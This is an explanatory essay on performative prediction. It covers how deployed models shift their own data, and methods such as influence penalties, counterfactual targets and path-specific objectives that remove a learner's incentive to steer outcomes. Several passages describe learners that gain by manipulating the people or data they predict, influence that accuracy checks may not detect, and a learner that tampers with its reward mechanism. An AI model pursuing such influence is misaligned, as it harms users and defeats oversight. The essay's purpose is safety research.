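# Estimating how a deployed model changes its own data, and why removing that influence depends on the estimate

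## How a model's outputs change its own data

Developers usually train a predictive model on records of past cases and then apply it to new ones. The standard theory of machine learning assumes that old and new cases come from one fixed source, which the model's outputs cannot alter. This assumption is safe for rainfall but poor for human behavior, which a model's outputs can change. When a navigation app reports that a road is clear, drivers switch to it and the road fills up. When a video site predicts that a visitor will like a clip, it shows the clip prominently, which makes the visitor more likely to watch. In both cases, the output helps cause the outcome, which then enters the records that developers use to score the model and train its successor. A deployed model's performative effect is the causal effect of its outputs on the data it later encounters.

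The economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that any authoritative economic forecast would change the activity it described, so theory and statistics alone could never make economic forecasting work. The reply was that a published forecast can still come true, which Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, trace to work from 1954 by Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani and, separately, by Herbert Simon. When a forecaster publishes a prediction ŷ, the outcome is R(ŷ), with both on a scale from 0 to 1. The forecast comes true if ŷ = R(ŷ). If R is continuous, its graph must meet the diagonal somewhere between 0 and 1, so at least one such forecast exists. In this setting, a forecast that comes true has no error, so no other forecast can do better. Machine-learning models rarely predict perfectly, though. When some error remains, a model can be the best one for the data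 it produces and still have more error than another model that produces data that is easier to predict.

### The distribution map and two kinds of good model

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) brought this feedback loop into machine learning. One of its examples is a bank that forecasts default from applicants' financial records. The bank charges more interest to applicants with a higher predicted risk, and the higher payments make default more likely. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) separates this from a second effect, in which applicants who know about the model may change their payment patterns to get a better score. The bank could perhaps account for the effect of the interest rate by forecasting default at a given rate. The applicants' changes are harder to correct for, because they break the correlations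 that the model learned from old records.

Let θ stand for the model's parameters and z for one data point, here an applicant's records together with whether he or she repaid. The loss ℓ(z;θ) measures the model's error on that point. The distribution map D(θ) gives the distribution of data that arises once the bank deploys the model with parameters θ. Performative risk is the expected loss on that distribution:

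PR(θ) = E[ℓ(z;θ)], with z drawn from D(θ)

The parameters θ affect the performative risk through both the model's error and the data. The performative optimum is the θ with the lowest performative risk. A performatively stable point is a θ that has the lowest expected loss when the data distribution is held fixed at its own D(θ). A bank at a stable point can retrain from scratch on its new loans and end up with the same model. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable points to echo chambers, since the data that the bank sees there never contradict its model. Another model that set different interest rates, and so led to different defaults, might have a much lower loss, but the bank's records would not show this.

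Most organisations deal with shifting data by retraining, and Perdomo and colleagues worked out when repeated retraining converges. The sensitivity ε bounds how far the data distribution moves per unit of change in the model's parameters θ. The constant γ measures how sharply the loss curves in θ, and β bounds how fast the gradient of the loss changes as the data change. If ε < γ/β, each round of full retraining multiplies the distance to a unique stable point by at most εβ/γ. The guarantee fails if any one of these conditions is dropped. They also showed that a stable point and an optimum lie at most 2Lε/γ apart, where L bounds how fast the loss changes with the data, so the two are close when the performative effect is weak.

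Repeated retraining may not converge when a model strongly affects its own data. *How to Learn when Data Reacts to Your Model* (Izzo, Ying and Zou, 2021) gives an example with a single parameter θ between −1 and 1, the loss zθ, and data z centred on a₁θ + a₀, where a₁ is larger than a₀ and both are positive. Full retraining alternates between −1 and 1 forever. Retraining by small gradient steps, if it converges, reaches −a₀/a₁, which is twice the optimum. A discontinuous distribution map may have no stable point. For convex losses, *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026) gives an algorithm that finds a stable mixture instead. A mixture picks one of several models at random, and it is stable if no single model would have had a lower loss on the data the mixture produces.

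### The two terms of the gradient

Suppose that the data have a density p_θ(z) that varies smoothly with θ. Performative risk is then the integral of ℓ(z;θ) p_θ(z), and the product rule splits its gradient into a part from ∇ℓ and a part from ∇p_θ. Because ∇p_θ equals p_θ ∇log p_θ, both parts are averages over the data that the deployed model produces:

∇PR(θ) = E[∇ℓ(z;θ)] + E[ℓ(z;θ) ∇log p_θ(z)]

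The first term, which is the gradient used in ordinary training, measures how the expected loss would change if the predictions changed and the data stayed fixed. The second measures the effect of changing the data while the predictions stay fixed. Hamaguchi, Hikima and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Gradient-Based Methods for a Broader Class of Optimization Problems*, note that ∇log p_θ averages to zero, so subtracting the average loss from ℓ leaves the second term unchanged. This makes it easier to see that a learner descending along the second term makes data points with below-average loss more common and those with above-average loss rarer, even if no prediction improves.

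Ordinary retraining ignores the second term. As Izzo and colleagues point out, gradient-step retraining follows E[∇ℓ(z;θ)] alone, and full retraining minimises the loss on the latest batch as if that batch were fixed. Ignoring the second term is sometimes a mistake. Hamaguchi and colleagues describe a seller who sets profit margins to maximise daily profit. A higher margin always earns more on yesterday's sales, so a seller who ignores the second term keeps raising prices while customers leave. Few people would object to a seller who accounts for falling demand, but many would object to a bank that sets its rates to make its borrowers easier to forecast, even though the formula is the same.

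### A forecast for a coin

Lin and Zrnic (2024), in *Plug-in Performative Optimization*, illustrate these ideas with a biased coin. In the simplest version, a forecaster publishes a number θ between 0 and 1, and the chance of heads becomes 0.5 + μθ. The parameter μ, set here to 0.2, determines the strength of the performative effect. The outcome z is 1 for heads and 0 for tails, and the loss is the squared error (z − θ)².

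The example represents the absence of a published forecast by setting θ = 0, which makes the chance of heads 0.5. This is a convention, because people might well respond differently to a published forecast of zero than to no forecast. *Evaluating and Correcting Performative Effects of Decision Support Systems* (2024) similarly points out that the framework of Perdomo and colleagues has no case in which nobody deploys a model. Comparing the world with and without the model requires adding that case.

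A stable forecast must equal the chance of heads it produces, so θ = 0.5 + 0.2θ, which gives θ = 0.625. If the forecaster publishes 0.5, heads come up 60% of the time. Retraining then moves the forecast to 0.6, which produces heads 62% of the time, and a forecast of 0.62 produces heads 62.4% of the time. Each round of retraining shrinks the distance to 0.625 by a factor of five, as the convergence theorem predicts with ε = 0.2 and γ = β = 2.

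For the optimum one needs the expected loss as a function of the forecast. Writing out both outcomes gives

PR(θ) = 0.5 − (1 − μ)θ + (1 − 2μ)θ²

and this is lowest at θ = (1 − μ)/(2 − 4μ), which is Lin and Zrnic's formula. With μ = 0.2 the optimum is 0.667. The first term of the gradient is twice the gap between the forecast and the true chance. The second term is μ times the difference between the loss on heads and the loss on tails, which comes to μ(1 − 2θ).

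| Published forecast | Chance of heads | Expected loss | First term | Second term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.2500 | −0.20 | 0 |
| 0.625 (stable point) | 0.625 | 0.2344 | 0 | −0.05 |
| 0.667 (optimum) | 0.633 | 0.2333 | +0.067 | −0.067 |

At 0.625 the forecast equals the chance of heads, so the first term of the gradient is zero. The loss there is 0.141 on heads and 0.391 on tails, so more frequent heads would lower the risk. The second term, and therefore the whole gradient, is 0.2 × (0.141 − 0.391) = −0.05. Because the gradient is negative, raising the forecast above 0.625 lowers the risk. The risk is lowest at 0.667, where the two terms cancel and the forecast overstates the chance of heads by about three percentage points.

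Hardt and Mendler-Dünner split any such move into learning, the change in loss on the current data, and steering, the change in loss from shifting the data. For the step from 0.625 to 0.667, learning raises the loss by 0.0017 and steering lowers it by 0.0028. The net gain of 0.0010 is under half a percent of the loss, but it grows fast with μ. At μ = 0.3 the stable point is 0.714 and the optimum is 0.875. From μ = 1/3 upwards the optimum is a forecast of 1, which at μ = 1/3 means forecasting heads with certainty for a coin that comes up heads five times in six.

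### Influence with and without an incentive

The pull from 0.625 towards 0.667 is an influence incentive, a part of the training objective that a learner can improve by changing the data instead of predicting them better. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) introduced the term "auto-induced distributional shift" for the wider phenomenon of an algorithm's own behaviour changing the distribution of its inputs. Krueger and colleagues do not think such shifts are bad in themselves. A working collision alarm, for example, makes its own warnings false by preventing collisions, as its designers intend. They are concerned about learners that cause a shift to get a better score when nobody meant them to.

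By their definitions, an incentive for a behaviour is present if the behaviour would improve performance. It is revealed to a learner if the learner would pick up the behaviour given enough capacity and training. A learner pursues the incentive if it actually behaves that way. An incentive is hidden if it is present but not revealed. At the coin's stable point, then, the incentive to exaggerate is present but hidden under ordinary retraining.

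In 2020, Krueger and colleagues built small tests of whether a learner would act on an incentive to change its own data. In one test, a learner predicts two random numbers, both with mean zero, so the intended prediction for each is zero. However, predicting above 0.5 for one number removes all the variance of the other at the next step, which lowers future loss. Learners trained with plain stochastic gradient descent almost never exploited this. When the researchers added population-based training, an outer loop that periodically replaces the worst-scoring learners with copies of the best, large populations often did. Another test used a game in which cooperation lowers reward now and raises it one step later. Q-learning, a standard reinforcement-learning method, kept cooperating in three of five runs with no outer loop, although the researchers had set it to value only the immediate reward.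 These toy environments contain the incentive by design, so they cannot show how often deployed systems act on one, but they do show that changing the training procedure can reveal an incentive even when the loss function stays the same.

Accuracy checks may not detect that a model is influencing the outcomes it predicts. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) shows how to find predictors that change the data and still make predictions that are computationally indistinguishable from the true outcomes, which roughly means that no efficient test can tell them apart.

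A model can also influence its data heavily without an incentive to do so. Ordinary retraining moves the coin's chance of heads from 0.5 to 0.625 without using the second term, and a learner that does use it adds less than 0.01. Krueger and colleagues likewise distinguish removing an incentive for a behaviour from prohibiting the behaviour. They often prefer removing the incentive, since they see no reason to prevent people from changing their minds in response to good arguments. Hiding the incentive does very little for someone who wants the coin left alone. That person needs a training target of 0.5, which does not appear in the data that the retrained model sees.

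### The unknown response

The forecaster can reach the stable point without knowing μ, because retraining needs only the latest outcomes. It can check for stability just as easily, by collecting data under the current model, refitting, and seeing whether anything changes. Certifying the optimum is harder, because it requires comparing the model on its own data with every other model on the data that *that* model would produce. *Trust-Region Optimization for Performative Prediction without Response Modeling* (2026) notes that the loss function is often known but the population's response is not. Lin and Zrnic stress that a learner observes D(θ) only for the models it has deployed.

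Once retraining has settled, every entry in the forecaster's log has a published forecast of 0.625, and heads come up 62.5% of the time. A coin with a starting chance of 0.5 and μ = 0.2 would produce that log, but so would a coin with a chance of 0.625 that no forecast affects. Records from before the first forecast might help distinguish these cases, but the world may have changed since then for other reasons. *Partially Performative Prediction* (2026) therefore models both the data's response to the model and an external shift that varies over time.

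Researchers have mostly avoided the problem by inventing how data responds to a model and adding that response to an existing dataset. Kehrenberg and colleagues know of no work that has collected a distribution map from real deployments. Such a map would cover only the models that somebody had tried, it would be tied to one model architecture, and collecting it could be very expensive or even unethical. The coin example has one unknown number and the bank example has a great many, but both leave open how anyone would learn μ.

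## What each way of removing influence needs to know

How much the forecaster needs an estimate of μ depends on what we want to do about the influence. Each proposal for removing it puts a different causal quantity into the training objective, even though the proposals sound similar.

### Leaving out the second term

The proposal that needs the least information is to continue ordinary retraining, which leaves out the second term and uses only data from the model now in use. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner present a convergence theorem for a learner that updates on a single data point after each deployment. The learner approaches the stable point if ε < γ/β, the updates shrink at a suitable rate, and their variance stays bounded. In the coin example, reaching the stable point removes the exaggeration, but heads still come up 12.5 percentage points more often than they would with no forecast.

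An outer loop that compares learners over several steps can bring the second term back, as population-based training did in the tests by Krueger and colleagues. Their remedy, context swapping, needs no effect estimate either. It trains many learners, each in its own copy of the environment, and moves every learner to another copy at each step, so a learner that has changed one copy is no longer there to benefit. The copies must not affect one another, and there must be more of them than there are steps between rounds of selection. In 2020 this worked in the two small tests but failed in a simulated content recommender. In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) attribute the failure to learners eventually returning to each copy, so that swapping weakens the incentive without removing it, and to the copies drifting apart in the meantime.

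### Charging for the effect

An influence penalty adds the estimated effect to the training loss. In the coin example, the added term could be λ(μθ)², where μθ is the change in the chance of heads relative to no forecast and λ is the weight of the penalty.

If p is the chance of heads and θ is the forecast, the expected squared error is the coin's own variance, p(1 − p), plus the squared gap, (p − θ)². Since p = 0.5 + μθ, the variance is 0.25 − μ²θ². A higher forecast therefore makes the coin less random, which is why the forecaster can reduce its expected error by exaggerating. A penalty with λ = 1 adds back the μ²θ², leaving 0.25 + (p − θ)², which is lowest when the forecast equals the chance of heads. The penalized forecaster therefore publishes 0.625, the same forecast that retraining reaches without using μ.

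A heavier penalty reduces the influence. At λ = 10, the forecast falls to 40% and the chance of heads to 58%. The influence drops from 12.5 points to 8, but the forecast is now 18 points too low. The penalty applies to all influence, including the part that any accurate forecast would have.

To compute the penalty, the designer needs to know the effect of every candidate model considered during training, including models that nobody has deployed. The designer also needs a baseline to measure the effect against. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) uses a learned model of users to estimate their preferences under both a new recommender and a baseline. One of its baselines is the user's initial preferences. A strong penalty for departing from that baseline gives the learner an incentive to keep users' preferences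 as they were, which goes well beyond removing its incentive to change them.

### Predicting an outcome that did not happen

A counterfactual target is the outcome that would have followed a baseline output. If the baseline for the coin is no forecast, the target is 0.5. The forecaster needs only that number, which is a single point on the distribution map, whereas the penalty required the whole line.

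The forecast of 0.5 would be correct if nobody saw it, but once the learner publishes it, the coin lands heads 60% of the time. The learner has no incentive to influence the coin, because its target stays at 0.5 whatever it publishes. Publishing the forecast still influences the coin, so the forecast is ten percentage points too low.

For the bank, the target is whether each applicant would have repaid at some baseline interest rate, but the bank observes repayment only at the rate it charged. Unlike "no forecast", "no loan" can't serve as the baseline, because an applicant without a loan has nothing to repay. A standard rate would work, and the records may include similar applicants who received it, a condition statisticians call overlap.

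A counterfactual target requires more causal knowledge than it may seem to. The bank already has the actual outcomes, so if it also knew the average outcome at the standard rate, it could subtract to find the average effect of the rates it had charged. It still would not know the effects of rates it had never tried, and an influence penalty may need those effects.

### The path-specific objective

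Designers may want a learner to benefit from some of its effects but not others. Most people would be happy for a recommender to gain loyal users by serving them well, but not for it to make users' tastes more predictable. Farquhar and colleagues propose an objective for such cases.

They begin by dividing the state of the environment into a robust part and a "delicate" part, which the objective protects. State is delicate if it is both hard to specify a reward for and easy to do harm by acting on deliberately. Political beliefs are one example, since it may be unethical for designers to rank them. An asset's price can be another, because deliberately moving it may be illegal. The mechanism that computes the learner's reward is also delicate, since a learner that altered it could escape punishment for doing so.

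Next, the designer chooses a default action ā and estimates how the protected state Z would develop if the learner took it. Call the result Z(ā). The designer then computes the return U that each candidate action a would earn if the protected state followed that course while everything else responded to a as usual. For later steps, the calculation fills in the policy that the learner expects to follow. The learner maximizes

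E[U(a, Z(ā))] instead of the usual E[U(a, Z(a))]

Subtracting the return of the default action, U(ā, Z(ā)), would give the path-specific effect as Judea Pearl defined it in 2001. That term is the same for every candidate action, so leaving it out does not change how the actions rank.

The argument that replacing Z(a) with Z(ā) removes the incentive to control Z uses a causal graph, in which arrows run from causes to effects. A learner can have an incentive to control Z only if a chain of arrows leads from its action through Z to its return, and the replacement cuts every such chain.

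Farquhar and colleagues illustrate this with a learner on its way to an ice cream. The long path is always open but earns only 1, because the ice cream has melted by the time the learner arrives. The short path earns 10, but a person is standing on it, whom the learner can push into the river. An ordinary learner pushes the person and collects 10. Under the path-specific objective, the person's position is protected, so the designer computes returns as if the person were still on the path. The short path then earns nothing even after a push, so the learner takes the long path. If the person falls into the river for some other reason, the learner takes the short path.

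This also applies when the learner caused the fall by accident. Farquhar and colleagues tested a version that acted at random 10% of the time. It occasionally pushed the person in and then used the empty path, so its average return was 1.43 rather than 1.

If the chance of heads is the protected state and the default action is to publish nothing, the path-specific objective sets the chance at 0.5, so the best forecast is 0.5. In this one-step case, the objective is equivalent to a counterfactual target. The two differ when the learner has other effects that the designer wants it to benefit from.

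### Filling in the baseline

Farquhar and colleagues describe three ways to obtain the baseline value of the protected state. They prefer a policy baseline, where the designer picks a policy that seems trustworthy and simulates how the protected state would develop under it. This requires an effect model good enough to simulate the whole system. A state baseline instead uses a rule for how the protected state changes by itself, for instance that people like their favourite topics slightly more each week. The simplest version holds the protected state at a fixed value, such as its current or initial value. This needs just a measurement, but it makes sense only if the state would not have changed much.

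In the coin example, this choice changes the forecast. Under ordinary retraining, the forecaster treats the chance of heads as fixed at its latest value and updates that value after each round, and its forecast ends at 0.625. A policy baseline of publishing nothing gives 0.5. The forecasts differ by 12.5 percentage points even though neither learner has an incentive to shift the coin in any given round.

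Data can at most show what would happen under each baseline, so they cannot settle which one is right. Carroll and colleagues wanted to know how tastes develop in a person who can see all content and choose freely. Nobody can observe such a person, so they substituted a recommender that picks items at random. This convention is workable, but a random recommender also influences the people who use it.

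### Why experiments fail beyond one step

Farquhar and colleagues state that no experiment can identify the path-specific effects their objective uses, except for effects within a single time step. The problem is any variable that the action affects and that then affects the return both through the protected state and by another route. One example is whether a user comes back tomorrow. Another visit may increase the return directly, but it also shows the user more content, which changes the user's tastes, and those are protected. The designer needs the return for a user whose visits follow the actual recommendation but whose tastes follow the default one, under which the same user might not have come back.

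Suppose that half of all users would come back under each of the two recommendations. Users' tastes shift if and only if they come back. The site earns 1 from each user who comes back and has shifted tastes, and nothing from anyone else. The required quantity is then the share of users who would come back under both recommendations. This share is 0.5 if the same users come back either way, and 0 if each recommendation brings back a different half.

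Every experiment gives the same results in both cases, because each user gets one recommendation and half of the users shown either recommendation return. Showing the same user both recommendations on different days would help only if the first did not affect the user's later behavior, which is what we are trying to find out.

Researchers who study causal mediation call a variable like the return visit a recanting witness, because it must take one value along one path and a different value along another. *Graphical models for mediation analysis* (2018) reports the general result, which Avin, Shpitser and Pearl proved in 2005, for causal graphs with no hidden variables, in which each variable has its own independent noise. Data on such a graph identify a path-specific effect if and only if the effect has no recanting witness. Farquhar and colleagues state this criterion backwards, evidently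 by mistake, since they then give a recanting witness as their example of the obstacle. Experiments on the action and the protected state cannot fully check that the noise is independent, so even the one-step case relies on an assumption. *On the magnitude, sign and ranking of recanting-twin path-specific effects* (2026) still describes effects with a recanting witness as generally non-identifiable without further assumptions about how the data arise.

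Stronger assumptions produce an answer. If whether a user returns under one recommendation is independent of whether they return under the other, the share in the example is 0.25. If the keenest half of users return under both, it is 0.5. Both assumptions fit all the possible data, so data can't be used to choose between them. Without either assumption, the share could be anywhere from 0 to 0.5. Farquhar and colleagues note that designers can assume independence in a simulated environment, and that milder assumptions may sometimes give bounds. A simulator lets a programmer run the same user twice, but the answer then depends on how the programmer wrote the random draws. Reusing one random number for both runs can give 0.5, while drawing a fresh one gives 0.25.

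Another option is to estimate a different effect. *Proximal Path-Specific Inference* (2026) sets the mediator, here the user's tastes, to the value it would have had under the baseline treatment if the recanting witness, here the return visit, stayed as it is under the actual treatment. This effect needs only one value for the return visit, and the paper shows how proxy variables can identify it even with unmeasured common causes. It would be a poor substitute as a training objective, though, because part of the incentive would remain. A recommender that brought users back would still benefit from the change in taste that their visits caused.

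*Proximal Mediation Analysis with Hidden Recanting Witnesses* (2026) considers an effect that holds the witness at its baseline value throughout. Researchers who can observe the witness can identify this effect given overlap, no unmeasured common causes, and independence between variables in different counterfactual worlds. A recommender trained on this effect would get no reward for bringing users back, even though its designers wanted to allow that influence.

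### Removing the incentive and removing the effect

Farquhar and colleagues accept that their baselines will sometimes be inaccurate, but argue that the incentive still disappears as long as the baseline value does not depend on the action or on anything the action affects. They are right, because if the same value of Z enters the return of every candidate action, no action can score better by changing Z, even if the value is wrong. For example, a forecaster who mistakenly believes that a coin would come up heads 30% of the time without a forecast will publish 0.3. The forecast is bad, but the forecaster gains nothing by influencing the coin. An influence penalty lacks this protection because its estimate varies with the action, so an error can leave some of the incentive in place.

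This condition is hard to meet in practice. Users click according to their actual tastes, so a recommender scored on observed clicks is scored on Z(a), whatever baseline its designers had in mind. To use the baseline instead, the designers have to compute whether a user with the baseline tastes would have clicked. This requires a model of how clicks depend on tastes and a way to measure tastes.

In 2022, Farquhar and colleagues tested the objective in the simulated recommender from Krueger and colleagues, with ten types of user and ten types of article. Users who clicked became more loyal, and all users became more interested in whatever the recommender showed them. The objective was set up to protect preferences but not loyalty. Over 100 random seeds, all three baselines reduced the drift in preferences compared with ordinary training, without losing much accuracy or appreciably changing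 how loyalty developed. The policy baseline, which used random recommendations, did slightly better than the others. Because the researchers had written the simulated users themselves, the experiment tested the incentive argument but not anyone's ability to estimate a baseline for real people.

Preferences drifted even when the recommender chose articles at random. They drifted faster when users saw the same topic more often, which is what an accurate recommender tends to show them. Neither case involves an incentive to change preferences. Farquhar and colleagues therefore add a safety condition called stability, which requires that side effects on the protected state be unlikely to do harm. They suggest that political beliefs might be fairly stable, since people already withstand influence from many directions. But they add that if the content a user finds most interesting would also radicalize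 them, a recommender with no incentive to change the user's politics will still radicalize them. They know of no way to prove in advance that a system is stable.

### Which proposals presuppose an effect estimate

For the coin with μ = 0.2, the proposals compare as follows. Each row assumes that the forecaster has the required quantity exactly right.

| Proposal | What the forecaster must know | Forecast | Chance of heads |
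|---|---|---|---|
| Drop the second term | Outcomes under the current forecast | 0.625 | 62.5% |
| Path-specific objective, latest value as baseline | Outcomes under the current forecast | 0.625 | 62.5% |
| Counterfactual target, no forecast | Chance of heads with no forecast | 0.5 | 60% |
| Path-specific objective, no-forecast policy as baseline | Chance of heads with no forecast | 0.5 | 60% |
| Influence penalty, λ = 1 | Effect of every candidate forecast | 0.625 | 62.5% |
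| Influence penalty, λ = 10 | Effect of every candidate forecast | 0.4 | 58% |

Only the penalty needs an estimate of how the effect varies from one candidate to another. Dropping the second term, context swapping, and a path-specific objective with a fixed baseline value require no effect estimate. A counterfactual target requires the outcome under one baseline output. A forecaster could observe that outcome directly by sometimes publishing nothing, but otherwise it has to come from an effect model. The same is true of a policy baseline over a single step. Over several steps, a path-specific objective with a policy baseline needs a simulator, as well as assumptions that no experiment can test. A designer who cares only about the incentive can use a rough simulator, with some loss of accuracy.

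Heads do not come up 50% of the time in any of the rows. The forecaster can avoid influencing this coin only by publishing nothing or publishing zero. Any other forecast has some influence, and the methods that work without an effect estimate cannot show how much. Finding out whether the remaining influence is large enough to matter requires estimating it, even if the training method did not.

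## When logged data reveal the effect

A deployed model's log is the easiest place to look for a performative effect, because nobody has to run an experiment to get it. In *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions*, Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang (2022) studied when such a log is enough to estimate the effect. Usually it isn't, however long the log grows, but they found three exceptions. All three depend on how the deployed model produces its outputs, and two also depend on how people respond to those outputs.

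### The quantity to estimate

In their causal model, a person's features X determine a prediction Ŷ, and the features and the prediction together determine the outcome Y. For the bank, X is an applicant's financial record, Ŷ is the predicted risk that sets the interest rate, and Y is whether the applicant defaults. The record affects default directly, since some people would struggle at any rate, and also indirectly through the rate. The target is

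M(x, ŷ) = E[Y | X = x, do(Ŷ = ŷ)]

This is the average outcome for people with features x if somebody set their prediction to ŷ. The "do" marks an intervention. Without it, the formula would be the average outcome for people with features x to whom the model actually gave ŷ.

An analyst who knew M could compute most of what the proposals in the previous section require, at least over a single step. A counterfactual target is M at the baseline output, and the penalized influence is the difference between M at the actual output and M at the baseline output. The analyst could also evaluate a new model before deploying it by applying M to its predictions.

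Kim and Perdomo (2022), in *Making Decisions under Outcome Performativity*, call this setting outcome performativity. The model's outputs can change outcomes but not features, and a person's outcome depends on the model only through that person's own prediction. For example, the predictions of a school's early-warning system can change whether a student graduates but not the student's past test scores. The setting excludes cases where applicants rearrange their finances to get a better score, because the model then changes their features.

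### Logs that leave out the predictions

Many logs record features X and outcomes Y but not the model's predictions Ŷ. An analyst can still use such a log to predict Y from X, but the fitted relationship then includes the influence of whichever model was running when the data were collected.

Suppose that Y = g(X) + αŶ, where g is the direct effect of the features and α is the strength of the performative effect. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues take the best predictor fitted to the old log and ask how much its loss rises when a new model replaces the old one. If d² is the average squared difference between the two models' predictions, this extrapolation loss satisfies

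(c₁/2) α²d² ≤ extrapolation loss ≤ (c₂/2) α²d²

where c₁ and c₂ are lower and upper bounds on how sharply the loss curves. Squared error has a curvature of exactly 2, so its extrapolation loss is exactly α²d². With α = 0.5 and d = 0.2 that is 0.01, and doubling either number quadruples it. More data of the same kind will not reduce it. The loss disappears only if predictions have no effect or if the new model makes the same predictions as the old one, which is what happens at a stable point.

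### Why recording the predictions is not enough

Now suppose the log does contain the predictions. Most predictive models are deterministic, meaning that they always give the same output for the same features. Call the deployed model f, and consider the function

h(x, ŷ) = M(x, f(x))

which ignores the prediction it receives and uses f(x) instead. Every prediction in the log equals f(x), so h and M agree on every entry. They disagree as soon as a new model gives somebody a different prediction that would change the outcome. Under h predictions have no effect, under M they do, and a log collected under f fits both equally well. This is essentially the whole proof that M is unidentifiable from the outputs of a deterministic model.

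The log lacks overlap, since no two people with the same features received different predictions. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) points out that risk scores generally have this problem, because developers compute them from the same covariates an analyst would want to hold fixed.

Comparing people who received high predictions with people who received low ones often detects an effect that isn't there, as Gower-Winter and Krempl (2026) explain in *Actions Have Consequences*. A good classifier separates people who were already likely to have different outcomes, so the two groups would differ even if nobody saw a prediction.

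### Random outputs

Adding randomness to the predictions is the most direct solution. People with the same features then receive different outputs, and the difference in their outcomes reveals the effect. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues call the required condition output overlap, which means that the old model could have given each person any prediction the new model might give them. Noise with an unlimited range satisfies this for every new model. If the noise never exceeds 0.1, the log supports conclusions only about models whose predictions stay within 0.1 of the old ones.

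Some systems already add noise to their outputs, for instance to achieve differential privacy, which protects the people in a dataset. In other settings, adding noise is hard to justify. The bank would have to charge partly random interest rates, and Mendler-Dünner and colleagues doubt that lending regulations would allow this.

Even when logged data identify the effect, the estimate can be imprecise. In a linear regression, the standard error of the estimated effect is roughly s/(r√n), where n is the number of records, r is the standard deviation of the noise in the predictions, and s is the standard deviation of the unexplained variation in outcomes. With s = 1 and 200,000 records, noise of 0.1 gives a standard error of about 0.02. With noise of 0.01, the effect is still identified, but the standard error is about 0.22, nearly half the size of an effect of 0.5, so the estimate wouldn't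 be much use.

Randomness can enter at other points too. If a prediction has an effect only through a yes-or-no decision, randomness in that decision is enough. Measurement error can also help if the analyst knows how the errors arise. For example, two students of equal ability may get different SAT scores and therefore different predictions. Another source is disagreement between equally defensible models. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026), a field experiment in selective college admissions, studies how decisions about the same applicant depend on which of several plausible predictions the human expert sees.

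The randomness must be unrelated to anything else that affects the outcome. Suppose loan officers sometimes override the model after talking to an applicant, and nobody records what they learned. The log will then contain similar applicants with different rates, but the officers' reasons for changing the rate may also predict default.

### A model more complex than the direct effect

Data logged under a deterministic model can still reveal the model's effect if the analyst knows enough about the form of the response. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues assume that the direct effect of the features and the effect of the prediction add up, and that the prediction's effect is proportional to the prediction. They also assume that the direct effect belongs to some family of functions, such as straight lines, and that the deployed model is overparameterized, meaning too complex to belong to that family.

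For example, let the true response be Y = x + 0.5ŷ, and let the deployed model be ŷ = x + x². The logged outcomes then follow 1.5x + 0.5x². An analyst who assumes a linear direct effect fits ax + bŷ, which equals (a + b)x + bx² on the logged data. Matching the x² terms gives b = 0.5, and matching the x terms then gives a = 1. If the deployed model had been ŷ = x, the logged outcomes would follow 1.5x, and any a and b that sum to 1.5 would fit.

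The result depends heavily on the assumption that the direct effect is linear. If the analyst allows a quadratic direct effect and fits ax + cx² + bŷ to the log from ŷ = x + x², the fit requires only that a + b = 1.5 and c + b = 0.5, so b can take any value. Each row below fits the log perfectly.

| Direct effect | Coefficient on ŷ | Outcome at x = 1 with the logged ŷ = 2 | Outcome at x = 1 with ŷ = 0 |
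|---|---|---|---|
| x (the truth) | 0.5 | 2 | 1 |
| 1.5x + 0.5x² | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.5x − 0.5x² | 1 | 2 | 0 |

The true direct effect is a straight line throughout, but the analyst has stopped ruling out the alternatives, and the log contains no evidence that could rule them out.

Mendler-Dünner and colleagues think the condition will often hold, because modern models are very flexible and there is no particular reason for performative effects to resemble the relationship between features and outcomes. But a developer trains the model to match that relationship. In the example, a model trained before any deployment learns ŷ = x. Retraining takes it to 1.5x, then 1.75x, and eventually to the stable point at 2x. Each of these models is a straight line, so no single round of deployment identifies the effect, although comparing rounds could identify it if nothing else had changed.

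More generally, a perfectly accurate model at a stable point satisfies f = g + αf, so f is g/(1 − α), a multiple of the direct effect. The x² term that made identification possible was a prediction error. A flexible model that has learned its task well may therefore not help with identification, however many parameters it has.

### Cut-offs

Many systems turn a score into a category such as "high risk". Suppose the model outputs 1 when x is at least 0.5 and 0 otherwise, and the response is again Y = x + 0.5ŷ. People at 0.49 and 0.51 are nearly identical, but their average outcomes are 0.49 and 1.01, and the prediction accounts for 0.5 of that 0.52 gap.

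Economists call this a regression discontinuity design, and researchers have applied it to a dropout-warning system in Wisconsin's schools. It requires that nothing else relevant changes abruptly at the cut-off. If a school also gave flagged students a new teacher for some unrelated reason, the jump would include the new teacher's effect too.

Mendler-Dünner and colleagues show that a cut-off can identify M for everyone, including people far from the cut-off, if the direct effect and the effect of the prediction are additive and the direct effect is smooth. The slope of outcomes within each category gives the direct effect, and the jump at the cut-off gives the effect of changing category.

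If the prediction's effect varies with x, the jump measures that effect only for people near the cut-off. Suppose outcomes equal x below the cut-off of 0.5 and 2x above it, so they jump by 0.5. This could happen because a prediction of 1 adds x to a person's outcome, which means it adds 0.9 for someone at x = 0.9. It could also happen because a prediction of 1 always adds 0.5 and the direct effect of x happens to get steeper just above the cut-off.

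### Measuring the action in between

When a prediction affects outcomes by prompting someone to act, recording the action provides another way to estimate the effect. *Evaluating and Correcting Performative Effects of Decision Support Systems* shows how to recover the outcomes that would have occurred without the model, even if every outcome in the data was recorded while the model was running.

Suppose a hospital alarm raises the share of patients treated from 20% to 80% in a group with the same features. If 10% of treated patients in this group die, compared with 40% of untreated patients, the alarm cuts the group's death rate from 34% to 16%. A model retrained on the new records would learn a risk of 16% and might stop raising the alarm.

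The hospital can recover the 34% without switching off the alarm by asking doctors, before showing them the prediction, what they would do. If they would treat 20% of these patients, the hospital combines that share with the logged death rates for treated and untreated patients: 0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 40% = 34%.

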